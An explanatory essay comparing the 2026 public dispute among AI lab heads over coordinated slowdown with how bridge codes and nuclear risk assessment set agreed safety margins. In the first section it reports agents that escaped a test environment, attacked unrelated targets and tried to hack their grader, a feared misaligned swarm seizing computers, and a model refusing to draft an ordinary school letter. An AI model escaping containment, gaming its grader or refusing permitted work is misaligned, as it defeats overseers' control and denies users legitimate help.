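# Engineering safety margins, agreed failure models and the dispute over AI risk

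## The argument that every AI developer has reason to build safely

A safety margin is the gap a builder leaves between the load a system must bear and the point at which it fails. Engineers set these margins for bridges and nuclear reactors, against failures they can describe and calculate. In September 2026 the heads of several large artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagreed in public over whether each company can make its product safe by itself or whether they all have to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, holds that each company can do it alone. On 15 September he wrote on the social network X that every AI lab has its own "responsibility" to go no faster than safe training allows, and that each has an incentive to do so and can take its own steps to that end, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*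 (2026).

Zuckerberg was responding to a proposal made only days earlier by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies, and after them governments, to coordinate limits on how fast the technology advances. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Zuckerberg did not, and later in the month he repeated his view to NBC News, saying "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," as The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise thinks that companies can solve their safety problems themselves.

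Zuckerberg gave two main reasons for labs to build safely. The first is that customers will reject a bad product. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as writing, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." An agent is an AI program that can take actions on its own, such as booking a flight or editing files. On this view, a lab that neglects how its agents behave will lose customers to labs that don't. The second reason is that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. As an example of a lab acting for such reasons, Zuckerberg pointed to Meta, which held back its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security without asking any rival to do the same.

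In August 2026, as The Express Tribune reported, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US state attorneys general, who alleged that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. A settlement that large would concern any board, but it came after millions of people were already using the products.

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, gives a longer version of the customer argument. It argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, and that they will distrust an agent that works against their interests, so a company that wants billions of users has to solve alignment first. Zuckerberg also argues the converse, that if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, the agents must be aligned with those people's interests.

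### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta belong to this group or compete to join it.

*Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) defines alignment as the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what humans want. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. A widely discussed case in September 2026 was one that OpenAI had disclosed in July. During testing, hundreds of its agents broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and got into an outside website. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance.

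Meta's essay defines alignment a little differently, as an agent sharing the goals and values of its user rather than those of the company that made it. Its example of misalignment is a rival's model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. That model may have behaved exactly as its developer wished, unlike the agents in OpenAI's test. Zuckerberg's point about customers applies most directly to faults that customers can see. A user notices a refusal at once but may never learn of a break-in on someone else's server.

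Suppose a bookshelf holds 20 kilograms of books and its board would snap under 60. If only the board could fail, the safety margin would be 40 kilograms. But the plugs that hold the brackets can also pull out of the wall, perhaps at 25 kilograms in old plaster. Each of these is a failure mode, meaning a particular way in which a system can fail. A failure model is an account of which failure modes exist, what causes each, and how likely each is. A householder whose failure model includes only the board would believe the margin is 40 kilograms when it is five, and wanting the shelf to hold would not correct the mistake.

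### The argument in four steps

Zuckerberg's case, with its unspoken parts filled in, runs as follows:

1. An unsafe AI system harms the company that built it.
2. The company can tell how unsafe its system is.
3. The company can act on that knowledge alone.
4. Therefore companies will make their systems safe without any outside agreement.

The two grounds in the September post, customers and liability, support premise 1. Few people in the industry deny that these pressures exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on something similar when he describes "market-like forces" that spread good practice from one company to the next. His example is recruitment. Anthropic asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. But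 he disputes that such pressure is enough. In a passage of the same essay that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei rejects the claim that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for regulation as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees, arguing that the incentives do not line up.

Premise 3 rests on the Muse delay, when Meta waited alone. But that delay concerned one product, and Meta's August essay presents waiting in general as a serious competitive disadvantage. It describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history, in which even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and warns that a policy delaying American releases by a month could put the country's lead at risk. The essay is also less absolute about acting alone than the September post. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which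 an AI system makes itself more capable, and asks all labs to watch such systems closely. If there is any sign of harmful behaviour, it says, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately".

Zuckerberg also recommends independent evaluators and wants more of them. The August essay gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and to review whether each release meets them, and it adds that an industry-wide version of this process would help. The conclusion in step 4 is therefore only that a lab can build safely without first getting promises from its rivals, especially about pace. It doesn't rule out outside scrutiny.

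Premise 2 gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. It is implicit in the NBC interview, where Zuckerberg said that a lab should take the time it needs "when it sees that there are issues". The argument therefore works only if the lab sees them. The prospect of lost customers and lawsuits influences a company's decision today only through its estimate of how likely they are. A company that sincerely believes its system is safe feels no pressure to delay it, however large the damages would be if it were wrong.

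### Why premise 2 is easier to accept for bridges

For a bridge, the premise looks sound. Two rival firms bidding for the same river crossing both know that steel yields, foundations settle and wind pushes on the deck from the side. They share an account of what can go wrong, and much of it can be calculated or tested. If one firm's design is too weak, its own engineers can find that out, and so can the client's. The firms do not have to consult each other about how cautious to be, because their profession has already settled most of that question and each firm can use what was agreed to judge its own work.

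The objection to Zuckerberg's argument is that AI developers may have no such shared failure model. Two companies could want safety equally, face the same customers and courts, and still take different precautions because they hold different beliefs about how their systems fail. Each would think its safety margin was ample, but at least one would be wrong, and wanting safety would not be enough for it to notice the mistake.

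In the dispute of September 2026, Amodei acknowledged that OpenAI's escaped agents had hurt no one and done very little economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is equally misaligned and more capable could seize control of computers across the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zuckerberg, who knew of the same incident, told NBC that developers should focus on making AI systems understand what users want and treat their information with discretion, and he complained of "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom". Neither man is indifferent to safety. Amodei's plan gives up useful progress for little benefit if his fear is exaggerated, but if it is accurate, a lab that follows Zuckerberg's priorities could be working hard to prevent the wrong failure.

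### What there is to agree about

"Agreement" about risk can refer to several things, and two companies may have one of them without the others.

Meta and Anthropic may agree on which failures are possible, and they are closer on this than their public exchange suggests. Meta's essay accepts that AI might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril", and describes how a self-improving system could come to command more effective computing power than everyone else combined. It is less clear what each company would count as the failure. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. That criticism is a little too sweeping, since the essay has a section on keeping control of superintelligence,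 meaning AI that surpasses human ability. But the remedy in that section does concern who holds power, because it would have people direct most of the world's computing power so that no single system or owner dominates.

People who agree that a failure is possible can still disagree about how likely it is. Meta's essay says that there are few precedents for judging the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. It notes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. Another reader could accept both statements and still estimate a much higher risk, reasoning that scarce expertise kept the number of cases low.

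Meta and Amodei also differ on what counts as evidence. Meta proposes to adjust its approach to biological risk if harmful examples begin to emerge, and it would treat adoption by billions of users as proof of alignment. Amodei treats a nearly harmless incident as grounds for slowing down now. He also wants outside evaluators to have an employee's access, so that they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Platformer's objection to waiting for examples is that nobody can "iterate our way out of" some harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

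Of these, agreement about evidence is especially useful because it helps people settle the rest. Two householders with different estimates of how much the wall plugs can hold can test them by hanging sandbags from the bracket. If both accept this as a fair test, they will end up with the same estimate. If one of them thinks the test is irrelevant to how the shelf will behave under books, the argument can continue until the shelf falls.

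### Reliability or arms control

The comparison with bridges treats AI safety as a problem of reliability. On this view, the builder, the buyer and the public all want the product to work, and it fails because of ignorance or carelessness. The usual remedies are tests, published standards and damages in court.

Arms control addresses a different problem. Rival governments may each prefer a world with fewer missiles but keep building them because neither wants to be the only one to stop. Each needs the other to show restraint and needs some way to check that it does. Amodei's plan has this structure. Its first step gives evaluators employee-like access, chiefly so that outsiders can verify a company's promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some forms of this agreement would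 need government help to be legal. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and he calls verification a serious challenge there too.

Neither side keeps strictly to one comparison. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators. He also compared AI companies with carmakers on the day of Zuckerberg's post, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and said that when one company has a safety incident, the others should examine their own records. Zuckerberg argues like a reliability engineer in September but more like a strategist in his August essay, which bases safety on a "balance of power" in which rivals hold each other in check without a treaty. He reasons that if only one person had a superintelligent tool for breaking into computers, hardly any system would be secure, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair every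 system.

Different comparisons test different premises. Bridges and reactors bear on premise 2 because they can show how builders learn that a system is safe, and how far that knowledge depends on a shared failure model. Two bridge firms do not need to trust each other to build safely, as long as both know what makes a bridge collapse. The history of arms control bears on premise 3 because it concerns parties who may understand the danger but cannot safely act on it alone. A treaty can fail even when the governments agree on exactly what a warhead does.

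## How bridge codes set a safety margin

For more than 50 years, American bridge engineers calculated the load a girder had to carry, multiplied it by a single safety factor, and made the girder at least that strong. In his ASPIRE magazine column *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), the engineer Dennis Mertz recalls that code writers chose these factors subjectively. Few bridges fell down, so the factors were evidently large enough, but nobody could say how safe the bridges were or whether short ones were as safe as long ones.

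Later codes treat strength and load as ranges of possible values. Two girders made to the same drawing differ slightly in strength, and nobody knows how heavy the heaviest truck of the next 75 years will be. A girder is safe if the two ranges hardly overlap.

### Resistance minus load

A member's resistance, R, is the largest load it can carry. The load effect, S, is the force that the bridge's weight and traffic produce in that member. The safety margin is R − S, and the member fails if the margin falls below zero. Since R and S are both uncertain, an engineer describes each by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values scatter around the mean.

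Suppose that R and S are independent, so that a weak girder is no likelier than a strong one to meet a heavy load, and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The margin then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the mean of R minus the mean of S. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances, because scatter in either quantity makes the difference between them less certain. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and failure:

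β = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A β of 2 corresponds to about 2 failures in 100, a β of 3 to about 1 in 1,000, and a β of 4 to about 3 in 100,000.

Suppose a girder has a mean resistance of 1,000 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 100 kN, and carries a mean load of 600 kN with a standard deviation of 60 kN. The mean margin is 400 kN and its standard deviation is √(10,000 + 3,600), or about 117 kN. So β is 3.43, and the probability of failure is about 3 in 10,000. If the traffic is less predictable and the load's standard deviation is 120 kN, the mean margin is still 400 kN, but β falls to 2.56 and the probability of failure rises about 17 times, to about 5 in 1,000.

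The safety factor, mean resistance divided by mean load, is 1.67 in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two girders. Under the less predictable traffic, the girder would need a mean resistance of about 1,180 kN to bring β back to 3.43, assuming that the standard deviation of the resistance stays at a tenth of its mean. The safety factor would then be 1.96.

### Turning a target into factors

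Designers of ordinary bridges apply factors that code writers have already adjusted to bring designs close to a chosen β, so they seldom calculate β themselves. These factors are called partial factors in Europe and load and resistance factors in the United States.

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a simple way to derive resistance and load factors, which the first girder above illustrates. The girder is most likely to fail when it is rather weak and the load is rather heavy. The most probable such combination, which engineers call the design point, has both resistance and load at about 706 kN. Codes usually state a material's strength as the value that 95 per cent of specimens exceed, here 836 kN, and in this simple case they state the load as its mean, 600 kN. The resistance factor is therefore 836/706 and the load factor is 706/600, both about 1.18. A designer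 who divides the stated strength by the resistance factor, multiplies the stated load by the load factor, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load will get a girder with a β of about 3.43 without doing any probability calculations.

If the code required a β of 3.8, the girder would have to be only about 6 per cent stronger on average, but its calculated probability of failure would drop from 3 in 10,000 to about 7 in 100,000.

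One set of factors has to serve thousands of different bridges, so code writers calibrate the factors by looking for the set that brings a representative sample as close as possible to the target. *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges* (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000) describes how this was done for the American code. Engineers picked about 200 bridges from across the country, covering the usual materials, types and spans. They gathered measurements of loads and strengths, fitted probability distributions to both, and chose a procedure for computing β. They applied it to bridges designed under the older rules and used the results to choose a target. Then they adjusted the factors until new designs came close to that target, and rounded each factor to the nearest 0.05. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) points out that more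 than one set of factors can meet the same target.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published the new code in 1994. For ordinary traffic, a designer multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.25, the weight of the asphalt by 1.5, and the effect of the traffic, including the bouncing of vehicles, by 1.75. Asphalt has a higher factor than steel or concrete because crews lay it less evenly. On bridges in Ontario, the asphalt averaged 3.5 inches thick, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of that.

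### The trucks behind the American target

The American target is a β of 3.5, or about 2 failures in 10,000, for a single member over 75 years. Andrzej Nowak led the calibration and wrote his report on it in 1991, before the code's committee had settled the final factors, so the report never quite matched the code. Kulicki and colleagues, including Nowak, later reconstructed the figures the committee had used.

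In the 1980s there were no reliable measurements of US truck weights, so Nowak's team used a survey that Ontario's transport ministry had done in the mid-1970s, when the two countries had the same legal weight limits. The surveyors stopped and weighed 9,250 trucks that looked heavily loaded. The team then calculated the bending and shear forces that each truck would produce on spans from 10 to 200 feet.

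The team had to estimate the worst load in 75 years from this sample, which they took to represent two weeks of heavy traffic. Seventy-five years is about 1,950 times as long, which means about 18 million trucks. The team plotted the calculated forces and extended the curves to the point expected for the heaviest of those trucks. For a 100-foot span, the worst bending in two weeks was 1.64 times the older code's design value, and the extended curve gave 2.00 times for 75 years. The two heaviest trucks in the sample did not fit the trend, so the team classed them as outliers and ignored them when extending the curves. Kulicki and colleagues acknowledge that this step involved "a considerable dose of engineering judgment".

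Leaving out the heaviest trucks may have made the estimate of the maximum truck weight too low. But the surveyors also preferred loaded vehicles, which probably pushed the estimate up, though nobody can say by how much.

The team also had to make a judgment about trucks travelling side by side. Observers on Michigan highways had noticed that about one truck in 15 had another alongside it, but they had no data on whether the two tended to be equally heavy, as two trucks from the same company with the same cargo might be. The team assumed that roughly one truck in 450 or 500 had an identical truck in the next lane. For bridges with two lanes of traffic, this assumed pair was the worst case and therefore set the design load.

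The evidence for strength is better and comes mainly from tests of steel and concrete. The strength of a composite steel girder, which acts together with the concrete deck above it, averages 12 per cent above its nominal value, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the mean. But part of that variation comes from errors in the engineers' formulas, and Kulicki and colleagues report that the figures for this part came from judgment alone.

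Once all the distributions are set, a computer can test a design by simulating it many times. In each trial, it draws a random weight, traffic load and strength, and records whether the total load exceeds the strength. For one steel plate girder, 30 of 100,000 trials ended in failure, which corresponds to a β of 3.43, the same as in the worked example. Across the main types of girder, designs that follow the final code have a β between about 3.5 and 4.0.

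The team based its target β of 3.5 on existing bridges rather than on a theory of how safe a bridge ought to be. Mertz explains in ASPIRE that they analysed a sample of bridges designed under the previous method, found an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, and adopted that as the target. Some short existing bridges had a β as low as 1.5, a failure probability of about 6 in 100, and nobody considered them unsafe. The new code made safety more consistent between bridges, but Mertz calls its level "still relatively subjective". Nobody can now repeat the full analysis, because the plans of the 200 bridges were in a University of Michigan office that flooded, and only six sets remain.

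### The Eurocode's target

The Eurocode, the European standards for structures, has a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings and bridges, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder gives targets of 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 where it would have minor ones. The Eurocode also has a one-year target of 4.7. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, shows that 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over 50 match only if failures in different years are independent. Often they aren't, since a girder that is weak in its first year is still weak in its tenth.

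The European target β of 3.8 is higher than the American 3.5, but European bridges are not necessarily safer, because the two targets cover different periods and are calculated with different distributions. Köhler could find no document explaining how the Eurocode's target was chosen. He tested generic steel, concrete and timber designs that just satisfied the partial factors, and their β was systematically below the target, at least with the distributions he assumed. By his account, the standard's factors are based more on long building tradition than on any target.

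ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, recommends a β of 4.2 over one year for a usual structure. That permits about ten times the failure probability of the Eurocode's 4.7. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of target levels for the second generation of Eurocodes as ongoing.

In principle, code writers could set the target on economic grounds, by choosing the β that minimises the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. But when lives are at stake, the answer also depends on how much a society will pay to prevent a death. Köhler reproduces estimates of about $3.2 million for the United States and $54,000 for Mali, at 2008 incomes and an interest rate of 2 per cent. Steel yields in the same way in both countries, but on this approach the lowest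 acceptable β for the same girder would differ between them.

### What engineers share and what they agree to assume

Two rival bridge firms use the same mechanics, so they calculate the same bending force for a given girder and truck. Either firm can break steel specimens in a laboratory and compare the results with published ones, and either can weigh trucks. Neither can choose its own β, because the law or the client sets it. *Aspects of Structural Safety* (Köhler, 2021) quotes Norwegian building regulations that require satisfactory safety for people and livestock. In the United States, the state highway departments that commission bridges are also the members of AASHTO.

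Both codes show that the target is a convention. The shape of the distributions is also largely a convention in their tails, the far ends where failures occur and measurements are scarce. The girder from the worked example had a probability of failure of 3 in 10,000 with bell curves for both load and resistance. With the same means and standard deviations, the probability is about 1.5 in 10,000 if both quantities follow lognormal distributions, which are skewed and never fall below zero. It is about 10 in 10,000 if the resistance follows a bell curve and the load follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for yearly extremes such as wind. The highest of these figures is about seven times the lowest.

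The American calibrators assumed a bell curve for total load, because a sum of many random quantities tends towards one, and a lognormal curve for resistance, because a product of many random quantities tends towards that shape. The truck data on their own did not follow a bell curve. Kulicki and colleagues warn that if the assumed shapes are wrong, the calculated β is wrong too, however many trials the computer runs.

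The calculation mostly leaves out gross human error, such as a designer misplacing a decimal point or a contractor omitting some of the reinforcing bars. The American figures for the variation in a structure's own weight allow for some human error, but β does not cover blunders on this scale. Köhler accepts that gross error strongly affects the true probability of failure, but still defends leaving it out. If blunders add 1 in 1,000 to the probability of failure whether or not the girder is slightly thicker, then thickening it reduces the total by the same amount as it would without blunders, so the best thickness is the same.

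This is a good reason to ignore blunders when choosing the thickness of a girder, but it doesn't justify reading the resulting probability as a forecast. Engineers try to catch blunders by other means, such as having someone else check the drawings. Vrouwenvelder remarks that quality assurance and reliability analysis have so far remained separate. The calculated probability also leaves out any danger that nobody has put into the model, like the twisting in the wind that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. To guard against overlooked dangers, codes require robustness, meaning that damage to one part should not bring down the whole structure.

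### Nominal probabilities and actual collapses

Engineers therefore call the result a nominal probability. Köhler argues that a failure probability belongs to the analysis, and that it is a mistake to regard it as a property of the structure, like its weight. Another analysis of the same bridge, with different assumptions, would produce a different number. Vrouwenvelder similarly interprets the probability as a degree of belief, because the data are too limited to support a true frequency. In his view, engineers should revise it when they learn more, for example from an inspection.

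Calculated failure probabilities are hard to check by counting collapses. If a country had 100,000 girders with a nominal failure probability of 2 in 10,000 over 75 years, one might expect about 20 to fail in that time. But a girder can fail without bringing down its bridge, because as it softens, the deck can pass the girder's load to those beside it. Nowak and Szerszen calculate that if two members each have a β of 3.5 and either can carry the load alone, the pair has a β of 5.3, or a failure probability below 1 in 10 million, provided that their strengths are unrelated. If the two are always weak together, perhaps because they came from the same bad batch of steel, the pair is no safer than one member and β stays at 3.5. A count of collapses would also include bridges brought down by ships, floods and faulty drawings, which are not part of a calculation about girders and trucks.

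*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* reports that structural failures in the United Kingdom killed an average of only 14 people a year over a three-year period, about half of them during construction. This figure counts deaths rather than failures and covers every kind of structure, so it cannot confirm or refute a β of 3.8. It does suggest that the whole system of codes, checks and inspections works well, including the parts that β leaves out.

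A number that depends so much on convention can still help to produce safe bridges, partly because the American team took their target from existing bridges. Suppose their distributions understate the chance of an overload by a factor of three, both for the old bridges that supplied the target and for new ones. A new bridge that meets the target is then still roughly as safe as the old ones, which have a long and good record. Köhler makes the same point about a recent calibration study for the Eurocode, which took the average reliability under the existing code as its target. He adds that this holds only if the error affects all the factors under adjustment in the same way.

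The condition can stop holding as circumstances change. The American calibration assumed that legal truck weights would not rise and that maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength. It used statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s. Nowak and Iatsko (2017) have since recalculated the factors in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*.

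When a firm checks its own bridge design against the code, it is in effect checking that the bridge is about as safe as thousands of earlier ones that the public has used for decades and found acceptable. Neither the firm nor its competitors need to know the true probability of collapse, as long as they all use the same procedure and the new bridge resembles the old ones. For the first structure of a new kind, engineers could still write down R − S and calculate β, but they would have no record of earlier structures to set the target β.

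## How reactor risk assessment estimates rare accidents

The United States approved nuclear reactors for more than 20 years before anyone had a usable estimate of how likely a serious accident was. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee led by the physicist Edward Teller. Without such an estimate, the committee relied on keeping people far from reactors. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the committee's formula for that distance in miles, which was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington State, that came to five miles. The circles around Hanford's reactors ran past the edge of the site, so the committee instead asked the contractor, General Electric (GE), for "foolproof" safety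 devices, which GE never found.

### Licensing without a probability

The AEC came to rely on design-basis accidents, a list of mishaps that it considered credible, such as a large break in the cooling pipes or the loss of electricity from the grid. A designer had to show that the plant could survive each one. The list excluded a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the designer also had to assume that the component most important for dealing with each accident, such as a pump that injects emergency cooling water, would fail. If cautious calculations still showed no melting of the fuel, the plant counted as safe enough.

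Plants also had several layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth. Metal rods enclosed the uranium, a steel vessel held the rods, emergency pumps could replace lost water, and a nearly leak-tight containment building surrounded the reactor.

Such rules are deterministic, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how probable an event is. To license a plant, builders and regulators had to agree on matters such as which accidents to plan for and how to calculate their effects, but not on the chance of a meltdown. However, the rules treated frequent and very rare accidents alike, and those that assumed one failed component gave little guidance on several failing together.

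In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed calculating the chance of a reactor disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. Within eight months GE found that it could not do this realistically. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and, as Bartel recounts, the statisticians and the reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In 1957 an AEC report estimated the damage from a major accident but not its probability, and some of the experts consulted for the report refused to give any number.

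A contractor working on a 1965 update put the probability of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognised that the contractor had not dealt properly with accidents in which several things fail for the same reason, and did not publish the update.

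### From initiating event to core damage frequency

The method that finally worked, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), follows the plan of the 1953 memorandum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the NRC, describes PRA as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

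Analysts start with initiating events, the disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a power cut. Each has a frequency, such as 0.05 per year if a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average.

Analysts draw an event tree forward in time from each initiating event. After a power cut, for example, the reactor should shut down, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so something must keep pumping water. The tree branches on whether the backup generators start and again on whether the pumps run. Every path ends with either an intact core or a damaged one.

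Analysts find the probability at a branch by drawing a fault tree, which runs backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the failure, such as a burnt-out motor or a stuck valve in a pump. An "and" gate joins causes that must all happen together.

Suppose that a plant has two backup pumps, that either can cool the core alone, and that each fails on 1 demand in 100. The system fails only if both do, so the fault tree has an "and" gate. If the failures are independent, the probability is

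0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both failed because of incorrect maintenance. This shared cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each pump a 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The probability that both fail becomes approximately

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 1,000.

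This is a common-cause failure, and it makes the system about 11 times more likely to fail even though each pump is as reliable as before. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help if the same maintenance crew could disable all three. The probability of system failure would stay at about 1 in 1,000, whereas it would fall to 1 in a million if the pumps failed independently.

Finally, analysts combine the numbers. If a power cut followed by the loss of both pumps always damages the core, this path contributes 0.05 × 0.0001, or 1 accident in 200,000 years, when the pumps are independent. With the shared cause, it contributes about 1 in 19,000 years. A real PRA may include thousands of paths, and the core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of those that damage the core. Analysts express it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

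Few of the inputs are known exactly, so analysts give each a range of possible values and carry the ranges through to the result. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With the skewed lognormal distribution often used in PRA, the middle value is 1 in 100,000, but the small chance of very high values raises the mean to 2.7 in 100,000. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so a plant with more uncertainty can look worse than another with the same middle value.

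### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished 1965 report. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

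Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people or more was 1 in a million per year for all 100 plants together, about the same as the probability of a meteor killing that many. They acknowledged that nobody could prove the study had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

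After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. The team had also dismissed fires and earthquakes as minor contributors to the risk, for reasons the reviewers found unconvincing.

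The reviewers were harshest about common-cause failure. A reactor shuts down quickly by inserting control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1 rod failure in 100 affected all three, the figure would be 1 in a million. The team had no good way to choose, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two figures would have been about 500 times higher.

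There was little evidence to go on, as one test result shows. Testers had found the rapid-shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany not working. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years and assumed that such a fault would last two weeks before a monthly test revealed it. On that basis, the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four or five times the figure in the study.

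Operating experience could not establish the overall core-melt rate either. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate was 200 times lower, so most of the confidence in it had to come from the model. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that PRA could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

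Some of the errors probably made the estimate too high. For instance, the team could not quantify how well operators would improvise in an emergency. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on a history of nuclear risk by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, retells an incident in which two operators sprinted to locked basement rooms to restart the backup pumps by hand. A reply to the Lewis review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that Rasmussen's average was most likely 12 times too high and found his error bars too small by a factor of 13. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he believed Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated.

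The two sides therefore disagreed much more about the total risk than about the method. Lewis's group judged the event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. Analysts had already used the trees to find that a faulty arrangement of check valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors. Plants with the same arrangement had since dealt with the problem. Engineers could find and repair this weakness without knowing whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

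### Rejection and recovery

The NRC (1979) accepted the review on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use PRA to compare accidents or designs, but could not base decisions mainly on the study's probabilities. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) notes that one official, Tom Murley, later recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff.

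Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal cooling pumps failed, and a maintenance error kept the backups from working. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck, letting cooling water escape. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators, misreading the situation, turned off pumps that the core needed. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

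Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had complained in 1978 that the NRC was neglecting this finding. The accident made the neglect hard to defend, and interest in PRA revived. But the accident did not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000. Bartel points out that the study had no path in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed. The reactor was also of a different design from the two the team had analysed.

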